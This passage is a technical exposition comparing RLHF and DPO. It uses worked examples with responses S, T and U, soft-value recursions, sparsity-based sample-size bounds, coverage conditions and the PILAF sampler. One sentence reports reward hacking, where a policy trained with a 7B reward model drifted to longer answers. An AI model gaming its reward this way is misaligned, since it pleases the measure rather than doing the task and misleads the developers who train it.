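### A better predictor that trains a worse policy

An example with three responses, S, T and U, shows how much the weights can matter. Their true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy is uniform, people compare all three pairs equally often, and the policy can only move probability between S and T. Its implicit rewards therefore have the form $(-w, w, 0)$. The reward class contains these functions and one more, which scores S at 1.6, T at 1.5 and U at 0.

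| Learned reward | Scores for S, T, U | Loss on fresh comparisons | T's lead over S (true lead: 1) | Regularized value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 1.6, 1.5, 0 | 0.571 | −0.1 | 0.890 |
| DPO | −0.43, 0.43, 0 | 0.651 | 0.85 | 1.870 |

RLHF's reward predicts choices better because it correctly places S and T well above U, which the implicit rewards can't do. Both rewards rank two of the three pairs correctly, so ranking accuracy would not distinguish them. But RLHF's reward gets the order of S and T wrong, and at this temperature the policy almost always answers with whichever of the two has the higher reward. RLHF therefore answers S, and its value is below the reference policy's 1. DPO's reward is wrong about U by a wide margin, but this does little harm because its policy answers U only about 1.4% of the time. The example meets the conditions of Proposition 9, and DPO's advantage is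 0.98 instead of 0.000005.

### Which rewards train well in practice?

The results so far assume that the policy stage finds the exact optimum. In practice, training stops early, so a reward model can also fail because the policy learns from it too slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a reward model's accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly, from its reward variance, the variance of its scores over the responses that the policy currently produces. The paper proves that as this variance shrinks, the time policy-gradient training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can still give nearly the same score to all likely responses, and training can then take arbitrarily long. Training can be far faster with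 a much less accurate model that gives a high score to one good response, at least for a policy with a free parameter for each response.

Razin and colleagues tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using a strong existing reward model in place of human judgment. One of the rewards they trained on was this "true" reward with its scores squeezed together, so that it ranked everything correctly but had low variance. Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on learned reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own pairs correctly. Across the rewards they tested, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy on an existing preference dataset was −0.51. The squeezed reward, which they built to be accurate and slow,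 contributes to the negative correlation, and they note that the relationship changes with the set of reward models. Over longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell. The more accurate models also usually reached a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence, so a comparison by regularized value would favour them more.

Benchmarks of reward models mostly measure accuracy on fixed pairs. The weights above suggest that these scores should predict results best when the final responses resemble the benchmark's, and the evidence broadly supports this. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its scores strongly predict performance in best-of-N sampling, which draws several responses from an unchanged model and keeps the highest-scoring one. For RLHF, which changes the model, an important factor was whether the policy and the reward model came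 from the same model family. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a higher score on the original RewardBench did not necessarily give a better policy, and that vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. A 7-billion-parameter reward model pushed the policy towards longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept lengths stable and gave better results.

Accuracy still matters. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) compared reward signals across two model families, on tasks that included mathematics and logical reasoning, and ground-truth rewards gave the largest improvement every time.

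## Why can a policy be harder to learn than a reward?

For language models, the policy class is more likely than the reward class to be misspecified. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy writes it one token at a time, so the probability it gives each token has to reflect how good the possible continuations are. The optimal policy can therefore be complicated even when the reward is simple. A complicated policy is more likely to lie outside the policy class, and estimating it can take more comparisons.

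### The value of an unfinished response

Let $h$ be a prefix, meaning the tokens written so far, and let $hs$ be the same prefix with the token $s$ added. The optimal policy reweights every finished response by $e^{r^\star(y)/\beta}$. To find the probability that it begins a response with $h$, add up the reweighted probabilities of all the responses that start that way:

$$\pi^\star(h) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(h)\,e^{v(h)/\beta}, \qquad v(h) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid h)}\big[e^{r^\star(y)/\beta}\big].$$

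The expectation is over the reference policy's completions of the prefix $h$, and $v$ is the soft value of that prefix. When the temperature $\beta$ is high, $v$ is close to the average reward of those completions, and as $\beta$ falls it approaches the reward of the best one.

Dividing the formula for $hs$ by the formula for $h$ gives the optimal policy's choice of the next token:

$$\pi^\star(s\mid h) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid h)\,\exp\left(\frac{v(hs)-v(h)}{\beta}\right).$$

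These probabilities sum to one over all tokens $s$, which gives a recursion:

$$v(h) = \beta\log\sum_s \pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid h)\,e^{v(hs)/\beta}, \qquad v(y) = r^\star(y)\ \text{for a finished response } y.$$

The calculation starts from the rewards of finished responses and works backwards to the first token. Rafailov and three co-authors published this result in 2024, and Shi and colleagues restate it and use it to compare the two methods. The reward model in RLHF has to approximate only $r^\star$, while the DPO policy has to capture $v$ at every token, and $v$ depends on both the reward and the reference policy.

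### A simple reward with a less simple policy

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, "red" and "blue", and every response is two tokens long. The reward is 1 if the response ends in blue and 0 otherwise. The reference policy starts with each colour half the time, and its second token differs from the first 90% of the time.

The recursion takes one step. At $\beta = 1$, $v(\text{red}) = \log(0.9e + 0.1) \approx 0.935$ and $v(\text{blue}) = \log(0.1e + 0.9) \approx 0.159$. Red has the higher value because the reference policy usually follows it with blue.

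| $\beta$ | $v(\text{red})$ | $v(\text{blue})$ | Optimal policy starts with red | Ends in blue after red | Ends in blue after blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.105 | 52% | 91% | 11% |
| 1 | 0.935 | 0.159 | 68% | 96% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 0.989 | 0.770 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The reward doesn't depend on the first token, but the optimal policy changes the first token's distribution at every temperature. At $\beta = 0.1$ the policy starts with red 90% of the time, because 90% of the reference policy's blue-ending responses start with red.

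A policy class that could adjust only the second token would be misspecified. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy in the class would have a regularized value of 0.547, compared with 0.620 for the optimal policy and 0.5 for the reference policy. It would miss about 60% of the possible improvement, even though a reward model with a single weight can represent the reward exactly.

Longer responses make the contrast sharper. If the reward still depends only on the last token, the soft value of a prefix is

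$$v(h) = \beta\log\big(1 + p(h)\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)\big),$$

where $p(h)$ is the probability that the reference policy, continuing from $h$, ends in blue. A ten-token response has 1,022 possible unfinished prefixes of at least one token, and each may have a different $p(h)$. The reward still needs one weight. Questions with a checkable final answer have the same structure. The reward model can look at the last line, while the policy has to favour, from its first words, the approaches that tend to lead there.

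Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more prone to misspecification than a reward model of the same scale. But the recursion shows only that the optimal policy depends on the reference policy as well as on the reward, not that a network of a given size can't express it. The policy network also starts as a copy of the reference policy, so it may already contain much of what it needs to predict how a response will continue. In some tasks the extra difficulty disappears. If the reward is a sum of per-token rewards and the reference policy chooses each token independently of the others, the continuations are worth the same whatever has come before, so the optimal policy adjusts each token's probability based only on that token's reward.

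Computing the reward from the optimal policy is still easier than computing the policy from the reward. The policy's log ratios add up to the reward, apart from a constant, while computing the policy from the reward requires an average over all continuations at every step.

### Is checking easier than generating?

Swamy and colleagues use this difference to explain RLHF's advantage. In many problems, checking a solution is simpler than producing one. Checking a path through a maze requires verifying that it reaches the exit and crosses no walls, while producing the path requires choosing the right direction at every junction. They call a reward model a verifier and a policy a generator, and say that a task has a generation–verification gap when the verifier is simpler than the generator.

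They hypothesize that in such tasks the reward stage of RLHF quickly finds a simple reward that fits the comparisons, and the policy stage then computes the optimal policy for that reward. RLHF therefore searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches the whole policy class.

The hypothesis assumes that the true reward is simpler than its optimal policy, and that training needs fewer comparisons to find a simple reward than a complicated one. The second assumption is necessary because, when the reward class equals the implicit reward class, there are as many candidate rewards as policies, so standard sample-size arguments give the same number of comparisons for both methods. Swamy and colleagues support this assumption with evidence that large networks trained by gradient descent tend towards simple functions, and that making them larger often does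 not raise the amount of data they need.

Their Theorem 3.1 makes the narrowing precise. For any subset of the reward class, RLHF with its reward stage restricted to that subset returns the same policy as direct maximum likelihood restricted to the policies that are optimal for rewards in the subset. The theorem requires that the policy class contain the optimal policy for the fitted reward, and that the subset contain the implicit reward of the policy that direct fitting selects. The proof doesn't rely on the subset being simple, so the theorem establishes which policies RLHF searches but not whether the search needs less data.

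The hypothesis is compatible with the agreement result, by which equal classes and equal data give equal policies, because that result ignores ties. Large networks can usually fit the same comparisons in many ways, and which fit they reach depends on how training moves through the class. The two-colour task shows how this can lead the two methods to different policies.

Suppose $\beta = 1$, both classes are unrestricted, and people make unlimited comparisons, but only between responses that start with the same colour. The reward model initially scores all four responses equally. In each pair, training raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount until they differ by 1. The two responses that end in blue finish at 0.5 and the other two at −0.5. These scores equal the true reward minus a constant, so the policy stage returns the optimal policy.

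Both responses in every pair have the same log ratio for the first token, so it cancels from the DPO loss, and training leaves the probability of a red first token at 50%. DPO adjusts the second token correctly, and its policy has the value 0.547 found above. Its implicit reward is 0.776 higher for blue–blue than for red–blue, although the two have the same true reward.

Neither method has data on how the first token affects people's choices. By default, the reward model gives the first token no effect on the reward, while DPO leaves the policy's first-token probabilities unchanged. Here the reward model's default is right. If people had also preferred responses that start with blue, by a reward difference of 0.776, DPO's default would have been exactly right and RLHF's wrong. RLHF's advantage therefore depends on the true reward being simple in the way that the reward model's training favours.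 Comparisons between responses with different first tokens would show which default is right, and with enough of them the two methods would agree.

Swamy and colleagues found similar evidence in a summarization task. They drew 25 summaries per prompt from their DPO policy, ranked them with a reward model fitted to the same human comparisons, and ran DPO again with the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries as pairs. The policy improved without any new human judgments, so the reward model must have generalized from the comparisons in a way that the DPO policy had not.

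That fits the hypothesis, but the second round also trained on fresh samples from the current policy, which might help for other reasons. To test whether more samples make optimization easier, the researchers nearly tripled the number of prompts used in online DPO, and the win rate barely changed. They say their hypothesis has the least evidence against it of those they considered. They also observe that the gap between reward models and policies appears on ordinary held-out comparisons, so better behaviour on unfamiliar responses can't be its root cause.

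### A reward that uses only a few features

Shi and colleagues prove a theorem based on this idea. They compare the two methods on responses of two tokens, $a$ and then $b$, because the methods solve the same regression when they use the same features for whole responses.

Each token has a vector of $d$ features, $\psi(a)$. The true reward is

$$r^\star(a,b) = \beta\big[\omega^\top\psi(a) + \psi_1(a,b)\big], \qquad \psi_1(a,b) = \psi_1(b) + c^\top\psi(a).$$

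The weights $\omega$ are sparse, with only $k$ of the $d$ entries nonzero. By construction, the second token's first feature, $\psi_1(a,b)$, depends on the first token through a vector $c$ that may have no zeros. The reference policy chooses the second token independently of the first.

With this reference policy, the soft value of the first token is

$$v(a) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r^\star(a,b)/\beta}\big] = \beta\,(\omega + c)^\top\psi(a) + \text{constant}.$$

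The reward model therefore has to learn $\omega$ for the first token, while the policy has to learn $\omega + c$. With five features, if the reward's weights are $(0, 0, 0.8, 0, 0)$ and $c$ is $(0.1, -0.3, 0.2, 0.4, -0.2)$, the policy's weights are $(0.1, -0.3, 1.0, 0.4, -0.2)$, none of which are zero.

The policy doesn't learn $c$ at the second token, where $c$ enters the reward, because the term $c^\top\psi(a)$ is the same for every possible $b$. A policy turns scores for the second token into probabilities that sum to one, so a constant added to all the scores cancels. The policy can express the effect of $c$ only by changing how often it chooses $a$. A reward model doesn't normalize its scores, so it can add the term when it scores the second token. Shi and colleagues call the general problem the "curse of value function".

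A sparse target needs fewer comparisons if the estimator exploits the sparsity. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, derived the error rates for two estimators of this kind. The first maximizes the likelihood over weight vectors with at most $k$ non-zero entries. The second, which computers can solve efficiently, maximizes the likelihood minus a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, known as an $\ell_1$ penalty. Theorem 10 of Shi and colleagues applies these rates to the two-token task. It measures the average squared error in reward differences over the $n$ compared pairs:

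| Method | Error in reward differences |
|---|---|
| RLHF, at most $k$ non-zero weights | at most of order $k\log d/n$ |
| RLHF, $\ell_1$ penalty | at most of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ |
| DPO, maximum likelihood | at most of order $d/n$ |
| DPO, any estimator, for large $n$ | at least of order $d/n$ |

With $d = 1{,}000$ features of which $k = 10$ matter, $k\log d$ is about 69. Ignoring constants, the first estimator's error is about 14 times smaller than DPO's.

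### What the reward model knows in advance

The comparison changes if both methods use plain maximum likelihood. The theorem fixes the weights for the second token at their true values for both methods. With those weights fixed, a reward model with first-token weights $\theta$ gives the response $(a,b)$ the score

$$\beta\big[(\theta + c)^\top\psi(a) + \psi_1(b)\big].$$

A DPO policy with first-token weights $\theta_P$ has the implicit reward

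$$\beta\big[\theta_P^\top\psi(a) + \psi_1(b)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

Setting $\theta_P = \theta + c$ makes the two equal. Unless the norm limits on the weights bind, the reward class equals the implicit reward class, and with plain maximum likelihood the two methods return the same policy for any number of comparisons. So the gap in Theorem 10 comes entirely from the sparsity constraint, which helps estimate $\theta$ but not $\theta_P$.

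The constraint works for the reward model because its features already include the vector $c$. People's choices depend on $\omega + c$ under both methods, but the reward model only has to estimate $\omega$.

This also qualifies the claim that no DPO estimator can beat $d/n$. The lower bound treats the whole vector $\omega + c$ as unknown and takes the worst case over it. But a developer can compute $c^\top\psi(a)$, up to a constant, without human judgments, by drawing second tokens from the reference policy and averaging $e^{\psi_1(a,b)}$. A version of DPO that applied the sparsity constraint to $\theta_P - c$ would be the same estimator as the sparse reward model and would have the same error. The lower bound therefore covers estimators that, like ordinary DPO, ignore how the second token's features depend on the first. RLHF computes the value of continuations in its policy stage. The theorem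 is best understood as measuring the error added by learning that value from human comparisons when sampling could supply it.

The dataset consists of doubled tokens, so people compare the response $aa$ with $a'a'$, and the model receives the same features twice. Moving weight from the first token to the second, in any entry but the first, therefore leaves every prediction unchanged. Shi and colleagues fix the second token's weights because they are easier to estimate, which also simplifies the proof, but no number of these comparisons would determine those weights. A developer who had to learn both sets of weights would need other data, and the theorem does not cover how the two methods would compare on it.

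The theorems also do not directly cover responses of three or more tokens. Shi and colleagues say that the intuition carries over, which is plausible because each further token adds another layer to the recursion. But the later weights would then be unknown too, and the simple form of $v(a)$ depends on knowing them.

### Does a better reward estimate give a better policy?

Theorem 11 turns the reward errors into losses of regularized value relative to the optimal policy. For RLHF, it gives upper bounds of order $\sqrt{kd\log d/n}$ with the constrained estimator and $\sqrt d\,(k\log d/n)^{1/4}$ with the $\ell_1$ penalty. For DPO, it gives a lower bound of order $d^2/n$, which holds only when $n$ is large enough. RLHF provably does better only when DPO's lower bound holds and RLHF's upper bound is below it.

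In the main text, the lower bound requires the number of comparisons $n$ to be at least about $d^2$, ignoring logarithms, which is 1 million when $d = 1{,}000$. The formal statement in the appendix is stricter and requires $n$ of order $d\log d/\lambda_{\min}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the coverage matrix. The paper assumes this eigenvalue is of order $1/d$, which makes the threshold $d^2\log d$, or about 6.9 million. RLHF's bound with the constrained estimator stays below DPO's until $n$ reaches $d^3/(k\log d)$, or about 14 million when $k = 10$.

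The upper end of the range comes from a loose step in the proof of Theorem 11, which bounds RLHF's loss by the error in the first-token weights. The proof could instead use the square of that error, which is much smaller when the error is small. By the identity from the first section, a policy loses exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star)$. RLHF's policy differs from $\pi^\star$ by a factor $e^{g(a)}$, up to rescaling, where $g(a)$ is the weight error times the features, so the divergence is at most half the largest value of $g(a)^2$. Shi and colleagues state the identity as a lemma but use it only for DPO's lower bound. The table also applies it to RLHF, again with $d = 1{,}000$, $k = 10$ and all constants left out.

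| RLHF's reward estimator | RLHF loses at most | Below DPO's bound when $n$ is under | Range in which the gap is proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained, as stated | $\sqrt{kd\log d/n}$ | 14 million | 6.9 to 14 million |
| $\ell_1$ penalty, as stated | $\sqrt d\,(k\log d/n)^{1/4}$ | 0.24 million | none |
| Constrained, with the identity | $kd\log d/n$ | no limit | above 6.9 million |
| $\ell_1$ penalty, with the identity | $d\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ | 0.014 million | none |

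With the constrained estimator, the gap therefore persists as the data grow, and DPO's bound stays about 14 times as large as RLHF's. But Yao and colleagues describe that estimator as computationally intractable in general and use it as a theoretical benchmark. Computing it requires a separate regression for every choice of 10 features out of 1,000, or about $2.6\times10^{23}$ regressions.

The practical $\ell_1$ estimator has no proved advantage at any sample size, with or without the identity. The same is true of the reward error in Theorem 10, where the $\ell_1$ bound is below $d/n$ only for fewer than about 14,000 comparisons. The reason may lie more in the bounds than in the estimator. Yao and colleagues also prove a faster rate of order $k\log d/n$ for the $\ell_1$ penalty, under a further assumption about the coverage matrix, but Shi and colleagues use only the slower rate. If the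 faster rate applied to their task, the $\ell_1$ estimator would have the same proved advantage as the constrained one.

Yao and colleagues' upper bound for the constrained estimator has a constant of about 1,300 for Bradley–Terry choices when the weights have length at most 1 and feature vectors differ by at most 1. So, as with the earlier bounds, the sizes in the table show only how the losses scale. For comparison, the largest size in Shi and colleagues' experiments on sample size was 9,000.

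DPO's lower bound of $d^2/n$ also depends on an unusual task. The proof takes the error in DPO's estimate, then chooses a reference policy and a vocabulary in which nearly every token's features point along that error or directly against it. The tokens that people compared make up a vanishing share of this vocabulary, so the final policy hardly ever produces them.

In a real task, the vocabulary is fixed in advance. If its features vary about equally in all directions, only about $1/d$ of the squared error affects a typical token. DPO's loss is then of order $d/n$, and RLHF's loss with the constrained estimator is of order $k\log d/n$. With 10 million comparisons, these losses are about 0.0001 and 0.000007. RLHF's loss is still smaller by the same factor, but a difference this small would be hard to notice.

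### Are real rewards sparse?

Yao and colleagues argue that people usually judge by a few factors. Someone choosing a phone may care about the price, camera and interface but not where it was made, and a reader's liking for an article may depend on a few key words. In their experiments, estimators designed for sparse weights predicted preferences better than common baselines, on both synthetic data and comparisons of language-model responses.

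Shi and colleagues cite that work's finding that an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of a pretrained reward model's features, which were held fixed. For $d = 1{,}000$ this means 42 to 75 features instead of 10, and the advantage of the constrained estimator over DPO falls from a factor of 14 to between about 2 and 3.4. With the rate of Yao and colleagues, which has the smaller $k\log(d/k)$ in place of $k\log d$, the factor is between about 5 and 7.5.

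Such a result shows that sparse weights work well, but it doesn't prove that the true reward is sparse. Sparsity also depends on the choice of features. Rotating a network's features and adjusting the weights to match leaves every score unchanged. A reward that depends on a single direction in feature space might have one non-zero weight before the rotation and 1,000 after it. Neither of the two estimators would then need fewer comparisons than plain maximum likelihood. Shi and colleagues suggest that other kinds of simplicity, such as low-rank structure, could play the same role, but prove nothing about them.

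A sparse reward does not always produce a dense policy. In the two-token task, the policy's weights are dense because the construction puts a dense vector $c$ into the second token's features. If $c$ were zero, the first token would not affect the value of what follows, the policy's weights would be as sparse as the reward's, and DPO with the same constraint would need no more comparisons than RLHF. RLHF therefore has an advantage in sample size only when the reward is simple, the estimator exploits that simplicity, and early tokens affect later rewards in a complicated way.

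## How much depends on which pairs of responses were compared?

With unlimited data, the mix of compared pairs affects the result only if the model is misspecified. A correct model gives the same answer for any pairs that link all the responses. Comparisons of S with T determine one reward difference, comparisons of T with U determine another, and the two add up to the difference between S and U. A misspecified model can't match all these differences, so the fit is a compromise in which the most common pairs have the most influence.

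### What each pair asks for

In the example of Gopalan and colleagues, S, T and U have true rewards 1, 2 and 0, the reference policy is uniform, and a single parameter $\theta$ moves probability between S and T. Near the reference policy and away from it, the implicit rewards are $(a, -a, 0)$ up to a constant, with $a = \beta\theta$. Each pair, taken alone, asks for a different $a$:

| Pair | True reward difference | Implicit reward difference | Best $a$ |
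|---|---|---|---|
| S–U | 1 | $a$ | 1 |
| S–T | −1 | $2a$ | −0.5 |
| T–U | 2 | $-a$ | −2 |

If the logistic function were a straight line, DPO would be a least-squares fit, and its solution would be a weighted average of these three answers:

$$a = \frac{n_{SU}\cdot 1 + 4\,n_{ST}\cdot(-0.5) + n_{TU}\cdot(-2)}{n_{SU} + 4\,n_{ST} + n_{TU}}.$$

The S–T comparisons count four times because a change in $a$ moves their difference twice as far, and least squares squares this factor.

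The formula also shows why the choice of pairs doesn't matter when the model is correct. If the true rewards were 0.5, 1.5 and 1, all three pairs would give $a = -0.5$, so their average would be the same whatever the weights. A developer could therefore test for misspecification by fitting the same model to different kinds of pairs. If the implicit rewards disagree by more than sampling noise, either the model class or the assumed model of people's choices is wrong.

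### Frequency and curvature

The logistic function is not linear, so DPO's result can differ from the formula's. The table separates the two effects at $\beta = 10$. The "frequencies only" column uses the formula, and the next column shows the result of minimizing the actual DPO loss with unlimited data.

| Comparisons | $\theta$, frequencies only | $\theta$, DPO | Expected reward | Regularized value |
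|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all S–T | −0.050 | −0.050 | 1.017 | 1.009 |
| All three equally common | −0.050 | −0.043 | 1.014 | 1.008 |
| Nearly all T–U | −0.200 | −0.200 | 1.073 | 0.941 |
| Ten S–U for each S–T and each T–U | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.987 | 0.982 |
| Nearly all S–U | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.968 | 0.935 |
| RLHF, any of these mixes | | −0.053 | 1.018 | 1.009 |

RLHF has a correct reward class here, so its result doesn't change with the mix of pairs. DPO matches it closely if S–T pairs dominate, because the policy can only trade S against T and these pairs compare those two directly. If T–U pairs dominate, DPO moves in the right direction but about four times too far. Expected reward rises by 0.073, but the penalty is 0.132, so the policy is worse than the reference policy on the objective both methods aim to maximize.

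Equal frequencies remove the frequency bias completely. The values of $a$ from S–U and T–U pairs, 1 and −2, average to the S–T value of −0.5, and this holds for any rewards because the differences add up. The remaining shift from −0.050 to −0.043 comes from curvature. DPO weights each pair by the average slope of the logistic function between the fitted and the true difference, which is about 0.24 for S–U, 0.20 for S–T and 0.18 for T–U. The T–U pairs, which give the most negative $a$, therefore get the least weight.

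The curvature effect is small in this example because the rewards are small. With rewards of 10, 20 and 0, the formula would give $\theta = -0.5$ for equal frequencies, but DPO would return −0.076 and RLHF −1.0. People would almost always choose the better response, and a logistic model gives nearly the same choice probability for a reward difference of 10 as for one of 20. So a balanced dataset can still leave DPO far from RLHF's policy.

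### How much the reference policy must cover

The mix describes how often each pair appears. Coverage is a weaker notion that describes whether the reference policy, which supplies the pairs, produces the relevant responses at all. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) used coverage to separate DPO from RLHF in *The Importance of Online Data*.

Global coverage here means that the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is at most $C_{\text{glo}}$ for every policy $\pi$ and every response $y$. Local coverage requires a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. The analysis assumes that both methods have learned rewards with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ over the reference policy's responses.

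Without global coverage, DPO can fail despite that accuracy. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses half the probability each and never gives a third, and the implicit rewards of the first two are both 0.1 too low. The difference between those rewards is right, so the DPO loss is at its minimum. An implicit reward is a log ratio of probabilities, so both responses are now less likely than they should be, and the missing probability goes to the third. At $\beta = 0.1$, the first two responses together get $e^{-1}$, or 37%, and the third gets 63%. The KL divergence is then infinite and the regularized value is minus infinity.

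RLHF avoids this if its reward model has bounded outputs, between $-R'$ and $R'$. Its policy scores at least as well as the reference policy on the learned objective, so $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ can't exceed the largest possible gain in learned reward, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

RLHF therefore needs coverage only within that distance. Song and colleagues prove that RLHF's regularized gap is at most of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C$ is the local limit. The corresponding bound for DPO has $C_{\text{glo}}$ in place of $C$.

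The separation depends on the bounded reward model. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would also fail on this example if its reward model could assign an unlimited reward to the third response. They justify the bound by noting that rewards are commonly clipped or normalized during reinforcement learning. They also show that DPO would have the same guarantee as RLHF if its policy class excluded policies beyond the same KL divergence. As in the earlier comparisons, RLHF's advantage comes from what the two classes contain.

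The size of the advantage is hard to judge. A language model gives every response some probability, so global coverage always holds formally, but that probability can be tiny. A 100-token response whose tokens each have probability one half has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. Local coverage can be poor as well. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL limit is 20, which allows a policy that always gives a response the reference policy gives about twice in a billion samples. Gopalan and colleagues also question whether DPO would ever output the policy in the counterexample. The DPO loss allows it, but many other policies have the same loss.

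Song and colleagues tested a remedy, HyPO, which adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty estimated on fresh responses from the current policy, which need no human labels. On a summarization task, with GPT-4 as judge, HyPO raised the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 42.2% to 46.4%, and that of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 44.4% to 50.5%. The KL divergence from the reference policy fell from 44.9 to 27.1 for the smaller model and from 69.0 to 49.0 for the larger one, so DPO drifts further from the reference policy than it needs to. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO had achieved in earlier work, and Song and colleagues suggest that a learned reward model may also generalize better.

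### Why coverage is not enough for a wrong class

The S, T and U example has excellent global coverage because the reference policy is uniform over three responses. No policy can make a response more than three times as likely as the reference policy does, so $C_{\text{glo}} = 3$. DPO still makes the policy worse if S–U pairs dominate. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not enough for DPO to find the optimal policy.

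Song and colleagues prove that global coverage is sufficient when the rewards are also accurate, so this example does not contradict their theorem. Even the best implicit reward here, $(-0.5, 0.5, 0)$, has a mean squared error of 0.5 after the best constant shift. The S–U data lead DPO to $(1, -1, 0)$, whose error is 2. The bound is then of order $3\sqrt2 \approx 4.2$, more than the range of rewards. Coverage limits how much an error grows when the policy moves away from the data, but a misspecified class has a large error before the policy moves.

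Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, weaken the coverage requirement further. They measure how well the data cover a policy by

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

and observe that the KL penalty grows too slowly to reflect it. A policy that always gives a response with reference probability 0.2 has $C^\pi = 5$ and a KL divergence of 1.6. If the reference probability is one in a million, $C^\pi$ is a million but the KL divergence is only 13.8. So a modest overestimate of a rare response's reward can pay for the KL penalty, although the data say almost nothing about that response.

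Their method, χPO, replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which is $C^\pi$ up to a constant and a factor. In the DPO loss this changes only the formula for the implicit reward, apart from a limit on how large a reward difference can get:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \quad\text{becomes}\quad \beta\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

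The number of comparisons χPO needs to compete with a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy. Methods without χPO's caution need good coverage of every policy in the class. χPO's guarantee concerns plain value, unlike that of Song and colleagues.

| Method | What the reference policy must cover |
|---|---|
| DPO | Every policy in the class |
| RLHF with bounded rewards | Every policy within a KL divergence of $2R'/\beta$ |
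| χPO | The policy that it has to match |

The new formula doesn't fix a wrong policy class. In the S, T and U example at $\beta = 10$, with nearly all pairs comparing S with U, χPO would set $\theta$ to about 0.049 instead of DPO's 0.1. It still moves $\theta$ in the wrong direction, but about half as far, because the new implicit reward changes about twice as fast near the reference policy. Huang and colleagues assume that the pairs come from the reference policy, which isn't true of that dataset. The assumption does hold in the example with responses C, D and E, whose true rewards are 1, 1 and 0. There, with the log-linear policy class and $\beta = 0.1$, χPO returns the uniform policy, as DPO does.

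### Choosing fresh pairs

Online DPO can choose how to sample its new pairs, so it can try to correct both the frequencies and the curvature. The earlier comparison of gradients gives the target. Improving the regularized value requires the weight $\pi(y)\,\pi(y')$ for each pair, where $\pi$ is the current policy, while DPO uses the pair's frequency times the slope of the logistic function. The two agree if the pairs appear with frequency proportional to

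$$\frac{\pi(y)\,\pi(y')}{\sigma'\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big)}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sigma'(z)} = 2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}.$$

This is the PILAF sampler (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025). The expansion on the right makes it practical. The constant 2 corresponds to drawing both responses from the current policy. The exponentials correspond to drawing one response from a policy proportional to $\pi^{1+\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-\beta}$, slightly further from the reference than the current policy, and the other from a policy proportional to $\pi^{1-\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}$, slightly closer to the reference. PILAF chooses between the two schemes at random and picks the second more often when the implicit rewards vary more.

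Theorem 2 of Shi and colleagues measures how well this works. Suppose that the true rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and that the implicit reward misjudges no reward difference by more than $\delta$. Then the gradient of the online DPO loss under PILAF is proportional to the gradient of the negative regularized value, except that the weight of each pair is off by a relative error of at most

$$\frac{\delta}{6\sqrt3\;\sigma'(R_{\max}+\delta)}.$$

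The error arises because PILAF uses the slope at the fitted difference, while DPO's weight is the average slope between the fitted and the true difference. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the weights are within about 5% of the right ones. A misspecified model class can't make $\delta$ small. In the S, T and U example, no $\theta$ brings every error below 1.5, and the bound is about 500%, which is too loose to be useful.

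The bound is pessimistic, though. These are the solutions for S, T and U at $\beta = 1$, where each online method has settled at the point where its own samples no longer move it:

| Source of DPO's pairs | $\theta$ | Regularized value |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, all three pairs equally common | −0.43 | 1.109 |
| PILAF | −0.73 | 1.146 |
| Current policy | −0.87 | 1.152 |
| RLHF, for comparison | −1.00 | 1.154 |

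Using fresh pairs removes most of the loss even though the model class is wrong. The weights under PILAF are off by 7% for S–U, 14% for S–T and 26% for T–U. Sampling both responses from the current policy does slightly better in this case, so PILAF's correction for the slope doesn't always help when the errors are large.

Fresh pairs also can't include a response that the policy has stopped giving. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO trained on S–U pairs reaches $\theta = 10$ and answers T about twice in a billion samples. Online DPO starting from this policy would sample almost only S and U, so $\theta$ would stay at 10. Starting from the reference policy instead, it would reach $\theta = -20$, which matches RLHF.

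### When fresh pairs fail and when they help

Shi and colleagues prove two results about online DPO that seem to conflict. DPO can do worse than RLHF, even with PILAF sampling, when the reward class is correct and the policy class is wrong (Proposition 4), but online DPO can beat RLHF when the two classes are equal and both wrong (Proposition 7).
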